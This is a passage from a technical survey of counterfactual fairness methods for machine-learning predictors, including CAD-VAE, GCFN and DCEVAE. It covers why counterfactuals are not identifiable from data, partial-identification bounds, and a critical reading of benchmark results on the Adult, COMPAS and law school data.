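Every design from DCEVAE to DCFDG needs someone to sort the features first, and images have no columns to sort. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-VAE*, a name that stands for Correlation-Aware Disentangled VAE, dispense with the sorting. The model's encoder divides an image into four codes:

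- $z_Y$ holds information about the outcome, for example whether the person smiles.
- $z_S$ holds information about the sensitive attribute, for example sex.
- $z_R$ holds information that the outcome and the attribute share. Despite the letter, it is not the hidden factor $U_R$ behind the non-caused features.
- $z_X$ holds everything else.

Four classifiers steer the information into the right code. One predicts the outcome from $z_Y$ and $z_R$, and another predicts the attribute from $z_S$ and $z_R$. The other two are opponents, which look for leaks: one predicts the outcome from $z_S$, and one predicts the attribute from $z_Y$. Training the encoder, the decoder and the two main classifiers minimises

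$$L = L_{VAE} + L_Y + L_S + L_{TC} + \lambda_{CMI} L_{CMI} + \lambda_{LRI} L_{LRI}$$

$L_{VAE}$ is the negative of the usual lower bound, $L_Y$ and $L_S$ are the errors of the two main classifiers, and $L_{TC}$ is a total correlation penalty that uses a discriminator to make the codes independent. A separate step trains the opponents while the encoder stays fixed.

$L_{CMI}$ makes the opponents as uncertain as possible, as measured by entropy. For a yes/no prediction, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the opponent gives each answer a 50% chance, and falls to 0.33 when the chances are 90% and 10%. The goal is for $z_S$ to add nothing about the outcome once $z_R$ is known, and for $z_Y$ to add nothing about the attribute. To simplify the calculation, the paper leaves $z_R$ out of the condition and minimises $-H(\hat{Y} \mid z_S)$ instead of $-H(\hat{Y} \mid z_S, z_R)$, where $H$ is the entropy.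 The simpler quantity is only a lower bound on the original, so minimising it does not guarantee that the original falls, because two codes that are each uninformative alone can be informative together.

$L_{LRI}$ controls how much information the shared code $z_R$ holds. It favors a $z_R$ that leaves the prediction uncertain on its own, which keeps $z_R$ from holding all the information. But $z_R$ should make the prediction nearly certain among people with the same true outcome or the same attribute.

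The shared code captures whatever the outcome and the attribute have in common, whatever the reason. In photographs of celebrities, with sex as the attribute and smiling as the outcome, replacing $z_S$ and $z_R$ with the codes of a person of the other sex added features such as make-up and moustaches, although the model had not been told that these features go with sex. Moustaches are an effect of sex, but a feature such as age, which is only correlated with sex in a set of photographs, can enter the same code. The main classifier for the outcome takes $z_R$ as an input, so its predictions can change when a person's sex changes.

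## Why data alone cannot show which hidden factors carry the effect

A model can fit the records perfectly, satisfy every penalty and still give the wrong counterfactuals. In the birthplace example, race ($A$) adds 2 points to the average job score $D$. At least two models fit that description, and they can be called the parallel and the mirrored model:

$$\text{parallel: } D = 2A + U \qquad\qquad \text{mirrored: } D = 2A + (1 - 2A)\,U$$

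In both models, $U$ is standard normal and independent of $A$. The equations are identical for people with $A = 0$. For people with $A = 1$, the mirrored model gives $D = 2 - U$, so a change in $U$ that raises the job score in one group lowers it in the other. Since $-U$ has the same distribution as $U$, both models produce the same distribution of data. The average job score is 0 for $A = 0$ and 2 for $A = 1$, with a variance of 1 in each group.

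The models have different implications for individuals. The person from the earlier example has $A = 1$, $R = 1.5$ and $D = 2.5$. Their income forecast, $R + D$, is 4. Their prediction from $R + (D - 2A) + 1$, which was counterfactually fair under the parallel model, is 3.

| Had this person's $A$ been 0 | Parallel model | Mirrored model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden factor $U$ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Job score | 0.5 | −0.5 |
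| Forecast $R + D$ | 2 | 1 |
| Prediction $R + (D - 2A) + 1$ | 3 | 2 |

If the mirrored model is true, the supposedly fair prediction changes by 1 for this person and by 1.6 on average over the population. The unconstrained forecast changes by 2.3 on average, so subtracting the group difference would remove only about a third of the unfairness. An analyst who believed the mirrored model would instead average each person's real and counterfactual forecasts. A person's real and counterfactual job scores always add up to 2 in that model, so the average is $R + 1$, which does not depend on the job score.

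An independence penalty cannot distinguish the models, because $U$ is independent of $A$ in both. The rest of a VAE's training objective cannot distinguish them either, because an encoder can flip the sign of $U$ for everyone with $A = 1$ and the decoder can flip it back. This leaves the reconstruction quality and the KL divergence from the prior unchanged, and a discriminator still cannot separate real triples from shuffled ones. Collecting more records or assigning $A$ at random would not help, since the data would still include only one of each person's two job scores.

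The correlation $\rho$ in Silva's counterexample is $1$ in the parallel model and $-1$ in the mirrored one. Any value in between also fits the data, and the person's expected job score under $A = 0$ is then $0.5\rho$.

The mirrored model seems absurd as a description of a whole career, but it is more plausible for part of $D$. If employers rewarded assertiveness in men and punished it in women, for example, the same hidden trait would raise men's job scores and lower women's.

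### What the causal graph settles

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the problem is general. They call a quantity identifiable if any two models that share the stated assumptions and produce the same data also give the same value for that quantity. Their theorem shows that if the analyst knows the full causal graph and it fits the Standard Fairness Model, the analyst can calculate the attribute's total, direct and indirect effects averaged over the population, over people with the same $A$, or over people with the same $R$.

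Effects are not identifiable for a single person, or for a group defined by a caused feature or by the outcome, unless the graph has no path for the effect to take, so that it must be zero. Counterfactual fairness conditions on all of a person's features, including the caused ones. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that if at least one caused feature lies between the attribute and the outcome, nobody can compute the quantities behind counterfactual fairness from data and the graph. This holds even if all the hidden factors are independent of one another. The reason is again that nobody observes a person under both values of $A$.

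Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with the salary example, in which a firm's bias in men's favour exactly cancels women's better performance. They then reverse the sign of the hidden factor behind performance for men only, and the effects no longer cancel for individuals. Had he been a woman, a man who performs one point above the male average would have earned the same in the original model and two units less in the altered one. Both models have the same graph and produce the same data, so an auditor with the complete salary records could not tell which is true.

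Kusner and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the analyst to supply the causal model, including its equations. Plečko and Bareinboim object that this asks for far more than a graph, because the analyst may need to know how decision-makers think or how a company's internal systems work. The objection is strong against any predictor that uses the hidden factors behind caused features, but it does not apply to a predictor that uses only $R$, which is fair under the parallel model, the mirrored model and every model in between.

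### When different hidden factors do no harm

Counterfactuals can be right even if the hidden factors are not unique. Suppose an analyst replaces $U$ with $-U$ in both groups and adjusts the equation to match. The person's $U$ changes from 0.5 to −0.5, but the counterfactual job score is still 0.5, because the equation undoes the change in the same way for both groups. The mirrored model changes the counterfactual because it flips the sign in only one group.

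*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) considers models in which a feature and its hidden factor determine each other. It shows that all such models that fit the data give the same counterfactuals if and only if they recover the same hidden factor, up to a relabelling that does not depend on the feature's direct causes. Here the direct cause is $A$, so the relabelling must be the same in both groups.

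This refines an argument by Ma and colleagues, who object to VAE-based methods because their hidden variables are not unique. They cite results on nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from a mixture of them. When the mixture can be any nonlinear function, many different sets of sources reproduce the same data. Ma and colleagues infer that the counterfactuals are not unique either. This conclusion is right for these methods, but it does not follow from the hidden variables being non-unique. If both groups shared the same relabelling of the hidden variables, the counterfactuals would not change, but nothing in these methods' training forces the relabelling to be shared.

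With several caused features, the data leave many more counterfactuals possible. Suppose race influences a job score and weekly working hours, whose hidden factors $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent and standard normal. A plot of $U_1$ against $U_2$ is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so an encoder could rotate it by 90 degrees for one group only without changing the distribution of the data. People with unusually good jobs in one group would then correspond to people with unusually long hours in the other. For someone with hidden factors of 0.6 and 0.8, the counterfactual could lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1 around the other group's average.

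DCEVAE, which Kim and colleagues designed with separate hidden factors for the two groups of features, has this problem. They prove that a model that recovers the joint distribution of $U_D$, $U_R$, $A$, $D$, $R$ and $Y$ also recovers the counterfactual effect, but the records contain only $A$, $D$, $R$ and $Y$. The parallel and mirrored models have the same distribution of $A$ and $D$ but different joint distributions of $A$, $D$ and $U$, so a model can fit the records perfectly without recovering the joint distribution the proof requires.

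The proof also calculates the wrong quantity, the probability of an outcome among people who have certain features after an intervention on $A$. A counterfactual instead starts from the features a person had before the intervention and lets those caused by $A$ change. The conclusion still holds, because anyone who knew the joint distribution could use it to carry out the three steps of a counterfactual.

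Recent work often assumes this problem has been solved. Generali Lince and colleagues assume a known formula that recovers a person's hidden ability from their features and attribute, and they leave estimating it to other methods. They then prove an upper limit on their predictor's unfairness that shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/3}$ with $n$ people in the data, so eight times as many people halve the limit. But $D - 2A$ and $(1 - 2A)(D - 2A)$ would both qualify as the formula, since each returns a hidden factor independent of $A$. The guarantee holds for whichever one the analyst picks, and more data brings the predictor closer to fairness as that formula defines it.

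### Assuming a steady relationship

*Causal Fairness Analysis* shows that the graph alone does not narrow down the possible models enough, so further restrictions are needed. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides earlier work on identifying counterfactuals into work that restricts the causal structure and work that restricts the equations. The usual approach here is to restrict the equations, most often by assuming monotonicity, meaning that a feature always rises or always falls as its hidden factor increases.

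Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that this is sufficient for a single continuous feature if the direction is the same for every value of its causes. The argument goes as follows for the job score:

1. Take two models that fit the data, and convert each model's hidden factor into a rank between 0 and 1. Every rank is then equally common.
2. The hidden factors are independent of $A$, so every rank is equally common within each group too.
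3. Within a group, one model's rank is a smooth, steadily rising function of the other's. If both are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that function must have a slope of 1 everywhere, since a steeper stretch would thin out the ranks and a flatter one would crowd them.
4. The two models therefore assign everyone the same rank, and so the same counterfactual.

In practical terms, people keep their rank. The person with $D = 2.5$ is at the 69th percentile of the group with $A = 1$, and someone at the 69th percentile of the other group has a job score of 0.5. If the direction may differ between the groups, the slope in the third step can also be −1, and a person at the 69th percentile may correspond to someone at the 31st, whose job score is −0.5. With $F_a$ for the cumulative distribution of $D$ among people with attribute $a$ and the same $R$, the two candidates are

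$$D_{a'} = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(D)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{a'} = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(1 - F_a(D)\big)$$

Monotonicity is a strong assumption, even though it allows the equation to be nonlinear and the effect of race to differ from person to person. It requires that all the talent, family money and luck behind a person's job combine into a single number, and that employers rank people by that number in the same order whatever their race.

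Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, call this unrealistic in most settings. Their example is cancer, which has many hidden causes, including genes, nutrition and lifestyle. They show what happens with two hidden factors $U_1$ and $U_2$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome $Y$ that follows

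$$Y = U_1 + U_2 - 1 \;\text{ if } A = 0 \qquad\qquad Y = U_1 - U_2 + 1 \;\text{ if } A = 1$$

Someone with $A = 0$ and $Y = 0$ must have $U_1 + U_2 = 1$, but any split between the two is possible. With $A = 1$, this person's outcome would be $2U_1$, which averages 1 but could be anything from 0 to 2, the whole range for the $A = 1$ group. Melnychuk and colleagues then construct a second model that gives the same observational and experimental results, but in which this person's average is about 1.114.

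That difference is small, but in general it can be large. If the analyst assumes only that the equations are smooth and allows more than one hidden factor, a person's expected counterfactual outcome can lie almost anywhere in the range of outcomes. To get useful bounds, the analyst has to limit the shape of the equations. The combinations of hidden factors that lead to the same outcome form a curve, like a contour line on a map, and Melnychuk and colleagues limit how sharply these curves can bend. A limit of zero gives the monotone models as a special case, and with no limit the bounds become uninformative again. An analyst can raise the limit gradually and see at what limit a conclusion fails. But it is hard to see how anyone would judge how much bending is realistic for the causes of a person's occupation.

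The theorem for steady relationships also requires the feature to be continuous. Occupation and marital status are categories without an order, and prior offences are counts, so the theorem does not cover most of the features in the Adult and COMPAS data.

### Training against the worst candidate

Ma and colleagues allow for more than one candidate counterfactual and train a predictor to be fair under the least favourable one. Their Generative Counterfactual Fairness Network (GCFN) learns directly how to turn the features that $A$ causes into the ones a person would have had under the other value of $A$, without inferring hidden factors.

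The first step uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a person's $R$, $A$ and $D$ and outputs two versions of the caused features, one for each value of $A$. GCFN replaces the version for the person's real $A$ with the recorded features, and the discriminator $C$ has to guess which of the two is real. The training objective is

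$$\min_G \max_C \; E\big[\log C(R, \tilde{G})_A\big] + \alpha\, E\big[\|D - G(R, A, D)_A\|^2\big]$$

where $\tilde{G}$ is the pair after the replacement, $C(R, \tilde{G})_A$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right answer, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The second term rewards the generator for reproducing the features it has already seen, which stabilises training. When the discriminator can do no better than guess from how common each group is, the features generated for people with $A = 1$ have the same distribution as the real features of people with $A = 0$ and the same $R$, and the reverse.

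In the second step, Ma and colleagues train a predictor $h(R, D)$ on the ordinary prediction loss plus a penalty:

$$L(h) = L_{CE}(h) + \lambda \max_{j} E\Big[\big(h(R, D) - h(R, \hat{D}^{(j)}_{A'})\big)^2\Big]$$

$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, and $\hat{D}^{(j)}_{A'}$ are the counterfactual features from the $j$-th of ten separately trained GANs. The maximum picks the GAN under which the predictor looks most unfair. A larger $\lambda$ makes the predictor fairer but less accurate. Ma and colleagues set it to 0.5.

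Their main lemma justifies the first step. It assumes the Standard Fairness Model, a hidden factor $U_D$ that is independent of everything that determines $A$ and $R$, and a single caused feature that rises or falls steadily and smoothly with $U_D$. Under these assumptions, the true counterfactual is one of the two candidates above, and a smooth generator trained on enough data converges to one of them. Which one it reaches depends on the random starting point and the training algorithm.

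A further lemma connects the penalty to real unfairness. If $h$ changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in its inputs, then, for every one of the trained generators,

$$E\big[(h(R, D) - h(R, D_{A'}))^2\big] \le 2K^2\, E\big[\|D_{A'} - \hat{D}_{A'}\|^2\big] + 2 \max_j E\big[(h(R, D) - h(R, \hat{D}^{(j)}_{A'}))^2\big]$$

The left side is the predictor's true unfairness, and the right side contains the generator's error and the penalty. The published version has $K$ in place of $2K^2$ and lacks the 2 before the penalty, because its proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which do not always satisfy it. For example, two gaps of 1 can add up to a gap of 2, whose square is 4, while the squares of the two gaps sum to 2. Even with the correction, if one of the ten generators produces the true counterfactuals, its error is zero and a small penalty guarantees little unfairness.

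The guarantee holds only if the ten GANs include the right one. With a single caused feature there are two candidates, but ten training runs may not find both. The same network has to reproduce a person's recorded features and generate the counterfactual ones, which may push every run towards the candidate that keeps people's ranks. Taking the maximum over the runs would then add nothing, and the method would depend on the assumption that employers rank both groups in the same order.

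Ma and colleagues acknowledge that when the sensitive attribute causes several features, the candidates form a continuum, like the rotations of the round cloud. Ten GANs can sample only some of them. In the Adult data, the paper counts five features as caused by sex (marital status, education, occupation, working hours and type of employer), so the lemma does not apply there.

They argue that the choice of candidate hardly matters if the caused feature varies little among people with the same $A$ and $R$. The average distance between the candidates is at most twice the feature's standard deviation among those people. In the birthplace example, the standard deviation is 1 and the average distance is 1.6, so the choice matters a good deal. It matters very little in the fully simulated data they used to test GCFN, where they gave the hidden factor behind $D$ a variance of only 0.01. But a feature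 that varies so little gives a predictor almost no information beyond $A$ and $R$.

A predictor that is fair under both candidates can also be much less accurate. Ma and colleagues leave $A$ out of the predictor's inputs because they think it could only make predictions less fair. But in the birthplace example, the predictor needs $A$ to work out $U_D = D - 2A$. Without it, a predictor that is exactly fair under the parallel model has to give the same answer for job scores of 2.5, 0.5, −1.5 and every further step of two points. Such a function is nearly useless for predicting an income that rises steadily with the job score. The best predictor of this kind is close to $R + 2p(R)$, the prediction from birthplace alone, and has an error of 2.80, compared with 1.80 for the fair predictor that uses $U_D$.

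Giving the predictor $A$ does not recover the difference if the predictor must also be fair under the mirrored model. The prediction must then be the same for $U_D$ and $-U_D$, so it can depend on how far a person is from their group's average but not on whether they are above or below it. The most accurate predictor of that kind is again $R + 2p(R)$. Requiring fairness under both candidates here means giving up the job score, which an analyst can do without training any GANs. With several caused features, a predictor has more options, because it can combine features so that the effects of $A$ cancel.

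### Reporting bounds

An auditor who does not want to assume monotonicity can report the range of effects that the data allow. Yes/no features give the simplest example. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women have a well-paid job, and that sex is unrelated to the hidden factors. Everyone belongs to one of four types: those who would have a well-paid job as either sex, only as a man, only as a woman, or as neither. The data show that the "either" and "only as a man" types together make up 60% of people, and that the "either" and "only as a woman" types together make up 40%.

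Several mixtures of these types are consistent with 60% of men and 40% of women having well-paid jobs. If 40% of people are "either", 20% "only as a man" and 40% "neither", then two thirds of the men with well-paid jobs would also have had one as women. If 60% are "only as a man" and 40% "only as a woman", none of those men would. The share can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 67%. Under monotonicity, which here means that nobody is "only as a woman", the share is 67%.

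Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, generalise this calculation. PC stands for path-specific counterfactual, since their measure covers effects along any chosen set of paths and for people with any chosen features, with counterfactual fairness as a special case. Their method has three parts:

1. For every variable, list all the ways in which it could respond to its direct causes. A yes/no variable with one yes/no cause has the four types above. However complicated the hidden factors are, each of their values leads to one of these responses.
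2. Treat the share of people with each combination of responses as an unknown. The proportions in the data are then sums of these unknowns, and so is the effect of the attribute, up to a known factor.
3. Use linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a sum under constraints that are also sums, to find the smallest and largest effect that agrees with the data.

The search covers every causal model that fits the graph and the data, so no method could give narrower bounds without more assumptions. The method allows hidden factors that influence several variables. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and calls the predictor fair if both bounds lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, unfair if both lie above $\tau$ or both lie below $-\tau$, and undecided otherwise.

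Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with four yes/no variables. When one hidden factor influenced the variables together, the bounds were useless. For one group, the true effect was 0.151 and the interval ran from −0.455 to 0.545. All four intervals they report are exactly 1 wide, the width an auditor would get from knowing the real prediction and nothing about the counterfactual one. The job example shows why. If the four types may be mixed differently among men and women, the women's jobs are no evidence of which jobs the men would have had as women.

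The intervals were much narrower when the hidden factors were independent. With a tolerance of 0.1, they lead to these verdicts:

| Group | True effect | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 | 0.505 | Undecided |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.078 | −0.021 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.232 | 0.128 | 0.285 | Unfair |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 0.150 | Undecided |

An earlier method by some of the same researchers left all four groups undecided. On the Adult data, with each feature reduced to two values, Wu and colleagues calculated bounds for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. At the same tolerance, four groups come out as unfair, one as fair and three as undecided. Bounds can settle a good share of cases without assuming monotonicity, but only for a given graph. The bounds of Su and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the graph but not about the counterfactual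 values.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes/no variable with five yes/no causes can respond to them in $2^{32}$ ways, more than four billion. Wu and colleagues note that we need to list the responses only for the variables that make the effect unidentifiable, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses random sampling instead of the optimisation. For categorical data, it proves that a hidden factor with a limited number of values can replace any hidden factor, however complicated. Seventeen values are enough for a factor that links four yes/no variables. In each round, the algorithm draws hidden values for everyone, equations that match the records, and probabilities for the hidden values, then calculates the effect. The COMPAS analysis discards the first 2,000 rounds, keeps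 the next 4,000 and reports the range of the middle 95% of results.

The outcome there is a risk score above 5 on the scale of 1 to 10. These are the intervals for how much more likely a woman would be to get such a score had she been a man, in percentage points:

| Women's records | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 prior offences, misdemeanour | 7.9 | 47.4 |
| Up to 2 prior offences, felony | −6.3 | 31.0 |
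| More than 2 prior offences, misdemeanour | −35.6 | 6.6 |
| More than 2 prior offences, felony | −40.8 | −2.0 |

The intervals are about 40 points wide, and two of them include zero, but they suggest that the direction of the effect depends on a woman's record. An average over all women would hide this. For defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, the interval for the effect of age runs from 2.9 to 36.7 points, in the direction of a higher score had they been over 30. The sampling did not converge for defendants with fewer prior offences, and the paper gives no interval for them.

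The counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero because the graph contains no path from race to the score, not even through prior offences. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, which treated prior offences as an effect of race, did find an indirect effect. The new analysis instead attributes the racial gap to spurious paths, with an interval from 23.5 to 27.7 points. The interval is narrow because, with no causal path, the spurious effect equals the whole gap between the groups, 25.4 points, which can be measured directly from the data.

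*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* interprets the 95% in these intervals as the share of models consistent with the data that give an effect inside the interval. But how often the sampler draws each model depends partly on the probabilities it starts with, and data cannot change the relative probabilities of two models that fit equally well. If the sampler started with the parallel model 99 times more likely than the mirrored one, that ratio would be the same after a million records, and the 95% interval would leave out the mirrored model's effect. The paper suggests approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled effects. This range is closer to the linear programming bounds, but it will still be too narrow if the sampler rarely reaches the extremes.

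## Test results on fairness and accuracy

Nobody can observe a person's counterfactual features, so researchers who test a fair predictor on real records have to score it against counterfactuals generated by a model. With simulated data, they can compute every counterfactual exactly from the equations they wrote, but the results then depend on how realistic those equations are.

### The measures

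Accuracy is the share of people whose outcome a model predicts correctly. When the outcome is a number, such as a grade, researchers usually report the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. For fairness, the tests use four kinds of measure:

- The total effect of $A$, measured here on the predictions instead of the outcomes.
- The counterfactual effect, as these papers use the term, is the total effect within a group of people who share certain features.
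- The individual gap is the average absolute or squared difference between each person's prediction and the one they would have received under the other value of $A$.
- Distribution distances compare all the predictions under one value of $A$ with all the predictions under the other. One is the MMD. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predictions would have to move to turn one set into the other.

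Suppose a lender's model gives two applicants repayment chances of 0.3 and 0.7. If both had been of the other race, the first would have received 0.7 and the second 0.3. The total effect is zero because the average is 0.5 either way, and the distribution distances are zero because both sets contain 0.3 and 0.7. Only the individual gap, 0.4, detects that race decides each applicant's result. It is also the only one of the four measures that matches the definition of counterfactual fairness.

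The counterfactual effects in the tests below are closer to averages than their name suggests. Kim et al. and Lin et al. compute them on the Adult data for four groups, defined by race and native country with two values each. Sex causes neither race nor native country, so by Plečko and Bareinboim's theorem, data and a correct graph are enough to calculate these effects. For the same reason, the effects do not test whether a model gets the counterfactual right for any one person.

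A model that gives everyone the same prediction is perfectly fair by all four measures, so a fairness score means little unless we also know how much more accurate the model is than a constant guess. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn 50,000 dollars or less, so predicting a low income for everyone is right about 76% of the time.

### Law school grades

The first test of counterfactual fairness used a survey of students at 163 American law schools. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores, with race and sex as the sensitive attributes. A fair predictor could not use any of the observed features, so they built two predictors from hidden factors. One uses an estimate of each student's knowledge based on the scores, and the other uses the errors left after regressing each score on race and sex.

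Tian and colleagues later used the same survey to test EXOC, their model with a hidden cause of the attribute. They protected only race and kept the 20,412 students recorded as White, Black or Asian. These are the root-mean-square errors from the two papers:

| Predictor | Kusner and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and sensitive attributes | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Scores only | 0.894 | 0.917 |
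| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Regression errors | 0.918 | not tested |
| EXOC | not tested | 0.902 |
| Same grade for everyone | not tested | 0.940 |

In the original test, counterfactual fairness raised the error by only 5% or 6%, but there was little accuracy to lose, because college grades and exam scores predict first-year grades poorly in this data. Compared with the constant guess in the last row, which predicts the same grade for everyone, the unconstrained predictor reduces squared error by only about 12%, and the predictor from inferred knowledge reduces it by about 8%.

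The two papers also differ on whether inferred knowledge predicts better than the raw scores. Either result is possible, because the model that infers knowledge takes race as an input and the raw-score predictor does not. The papers also use different samples and protected attributes.

Tian and colleagues found that the Wasserstein distance between predictions fell from 82.7 for the unconstrained predictor to 12.4 for the one without race, 3.98 for inferred knowledge and 3.88 for EXOC. The error in predicted grades is never above one, so distances as large as 82.7 must be on some other scale, and only their ratios are meaningful. EXOC's lead over inferred knowledge is smaller than the variation between runs (about 0.25 for the distance and 0.005 for the error), so the two methods are tied on this data set.

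### Dropping the caused features

Su and colleagues measured on three data sets how much accuracy a model loses when it uses only the features that the sensitive attribute doesn't cause. In Adult and COMPAS, the sensitive attributes were sex and race. The third data set, ACSPublicCoverage, comes from the American Community Survey and has 205,458 rows. The task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Every method used the same small neural network, and the results are averages over ten random splits into training and test data.

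The paper's own method uses all the features, then randomly alters some predictions to keep the attribute's possible effect small. Unfairness here is the gap between predictions in the real world and the counterfactual one.

| Predictor | Adult: accuracy | Adult: unfairness | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: unfairness | Insurance: accuracy | Insurance: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and $A$ | 78.7% | 0.193 | 68.3% | 0.232 | 78.4% | 0.247 |
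| All features except $A$ | 78.0% | 0.153 | 68.0% | 0.226 | 78.2% | 0.229 |
| Demographic parity enforced | 77.3% | 0.149 | 66.7% | 0.141 | 77.2% | 0.157 |
| Non-caused features, learned graph | 70.4% | 0.097 | 63.1% | 0.188 | 71.9% | 0.077 |
| Non-caused features, reference graph | 68.5% | 0.000 | 61.4% | 0.000 | 69.4% | 0.000 |
| Su and colleagues' method | 75.3% | 0.043 | 65.2% | 0.048 | 74.8% | 0.037 |

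Deleting only the sensitive attribute does little to reduce unfairness, which falls by a fifth on Adult and 3% on COMPAS. Restricting the predictor to features that the attribute does not cause, according to the learned graph, lowers accuracy by five to eight percentage points. Su and colleagues' method lowers it by three to four points and has much lower unfairness.

The Adult results need caution. Su and colleagues used all 48,842 records, so predicting low income for everyone should be right 76% of the time, with no unfairness. Their method reaches 75.3%, and the two predictors limited to non-caused features do worse, although even a network with nothing useful to learn should arrive at that constant prediction. Perhaps the researchers changed the mix of high and low earners, or perhaps the training went badly. Either way, these figures are a poor guide to how much counterfactual fairness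 reduces accuracy on Adult. The COMPAS result is easier to accept, because 65.2% is well above the share of defendants who did not reoffend, which is a little over half.

The unfairness scores also have a problem, because the reference graph is only a random pick from the learned ones. The predictor built from the reference graph scores zero, by the non-descendant lemma. The predictor built from the learned graph scores 0.188 on COMPAS, so the two graphs differ on which features race causes. Part of that 0.188 reflects this difference rather than unfairness to real defendants.

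Su and colleagues' simulations avoid both problems because the researchers know the true graph. With 20 variables and 2,000 rows, a network using all the features had 85.7% accuracy and an unfairness of 0.211. Using only the true non-descendants of the sensitive attribute lowered accuracy to 77.9% and unfairness to zero. Using the non-descendants in a learned graph gave 79.5% and 0.057, and Su and colleagues' method gave 83.5% and 0.044.

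Across the four graph sizes, the predictor that kept information from caused features was 1.6 to 4.0 points more accurate than the one that used a learned graph to decide which features to drop. Its unfairness was about the same with 10 variables (0.053 against 0.052) and lower with more variables. So caused features contain information worth keeping, at least when the equations are as simple as the ones in these simulations.

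### Effects estimated with separate hidden factors

Kim and colleagues ran their main test of DCEVAE, the VAE with one hidden factor for each group of features, on the Adult data set. They trained it without a fairness penalty, generated data from it and compared the effect of sex in the generated data with a reference value. They also trained a logistic regression on each generated data set and tested it on data from real people.

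CausalGAN, one of the comparison models, is a generative adversarial network that needs the complete causal graph. CVAE is an ordinary VAE that takes extra inputs as conditions.

| Source of the data | Total effect of sex | Summed error in four groups | Accuracy on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult records | 0.194 | – | 81.6% |
| CausalGAN | 0.196 | 0.137 | 78.1% |
| CVAE | 0.151 | 0.152 | 79.5% |
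| CEVAE | 0.095 | 0.340 | 79.1% |
| mCEVAE | 0.148 | 0.179 | 78.8% |
| DCEVAE | 0.183 | 0.092 | 81.0% |

The third column gives the sum of the errors in the counterfactual effect for the four groups by race and native country. The paper's formula divides this sum by four, but the printed figures match the undivided sum. DCEVAE has the smallest error and comes close to the reference without being given the whole graph. CEVAE finds only half of the effect, as expected of a model that stores the influence of sex in its hidden factor.

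The reference value of 0.194 undermines the test as evidence that the model separates causation from correlation. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the Adult data earn more than 50,000 dollars, a gap of 0.19. The value Kim and colleagues treat as the true effect is therefore practically the raw gap, as if none of it came from age, race or native country. Sex is correlated with both age and race in this data, so a model that correctly attributed part of the gap to age would have a larger error than one that attributed all of it to sex.

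mCEVAE treats every group difference as an effect of the attribute, so in principle it should have matched this reference best. Its score was 0.148, which means it fitted the data poorly. DCEVAE's lead over it may come as much from better training as from the second hidden factor. CEVAE also shows signs of poor fit: when trained on its data, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) had 76.15% accuracy in every run, the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

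With the fairness penalty on, Kim and colleagues compared DCEVAE with CFGAN, a generative adversarial network that produces fair data from a complete causal graph. CFGAN's data produced the most accurate classifiers, with small effects of sex. DCEVAE came close without the graph. When CFGAN received an incomplete graph, its accuracy fell and the effects of sex grew, which is a practical reason to use the two lists instead of a full graph.

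#### Moustaches

The photographs in the same paper test this separation more directly. The sensitive attribute is having a moustache, and being male is correlated with it but not caused by it, so adding a moustache to a photograph of a woman should not change her sex. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such features and applied it to each model's altered images. Its label for being male matched the unaltered version in 93.9% of cases for DCEVAE, 89.0% for CEVAE, 85.8% for CVAE and 84.7% for mCEVAE. As the theory predicts, DCEVAE, which is designed to keep correlated features, did best, and mCEVAE, which erases them, did worst.

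However, a model that returned every photograph unchanged would keep a person's sex every time. The classifier agreed with the intended moustache label in only about half of the images for both DCEVAE and mCEVAE. DCEVAE therefore alters less of what it should leave alone, but it often fails to make the intended change.

### Counterfactuals from a scoring model

Tian and colleagues also tested EXOC on Adult with race as the sensitive attribute. One of the methods they compared it with, CLAIRE, trains on real people's records and generated counterfactual versions of them.

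| Predictor | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| All features and race | 79.1% | 6.99 |
| All features except race | 80.0% | 2.43 |
| Inferred knowledge | 72.7% | 1.62 |
| CLAIRE | 73.7% | 1.67 |
| EXOC | 74.8% | 1.58 |
| Same answer for everyone | 72.4% | 0.00 |

The unconstrained model beats a constant guess by 6.7 percentage points. EXOC beats it by 2.4 points, about a third as much, and the predictor based on inferred knowledge beats it by almost nothing. Even these small gains may be overstated, because the constant guess scores 72.4% here, while the Adult data would lead one to expect 76%. If 76% is correct, EXOC is no better than predicting a low income for everyone.

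Tian and colleagues trained a separate VAE to generate the counterfactual version of each person that they needed to score the predictors. This VAE has the same design as mCEVAE, which models every difference between the groups as caused by race.

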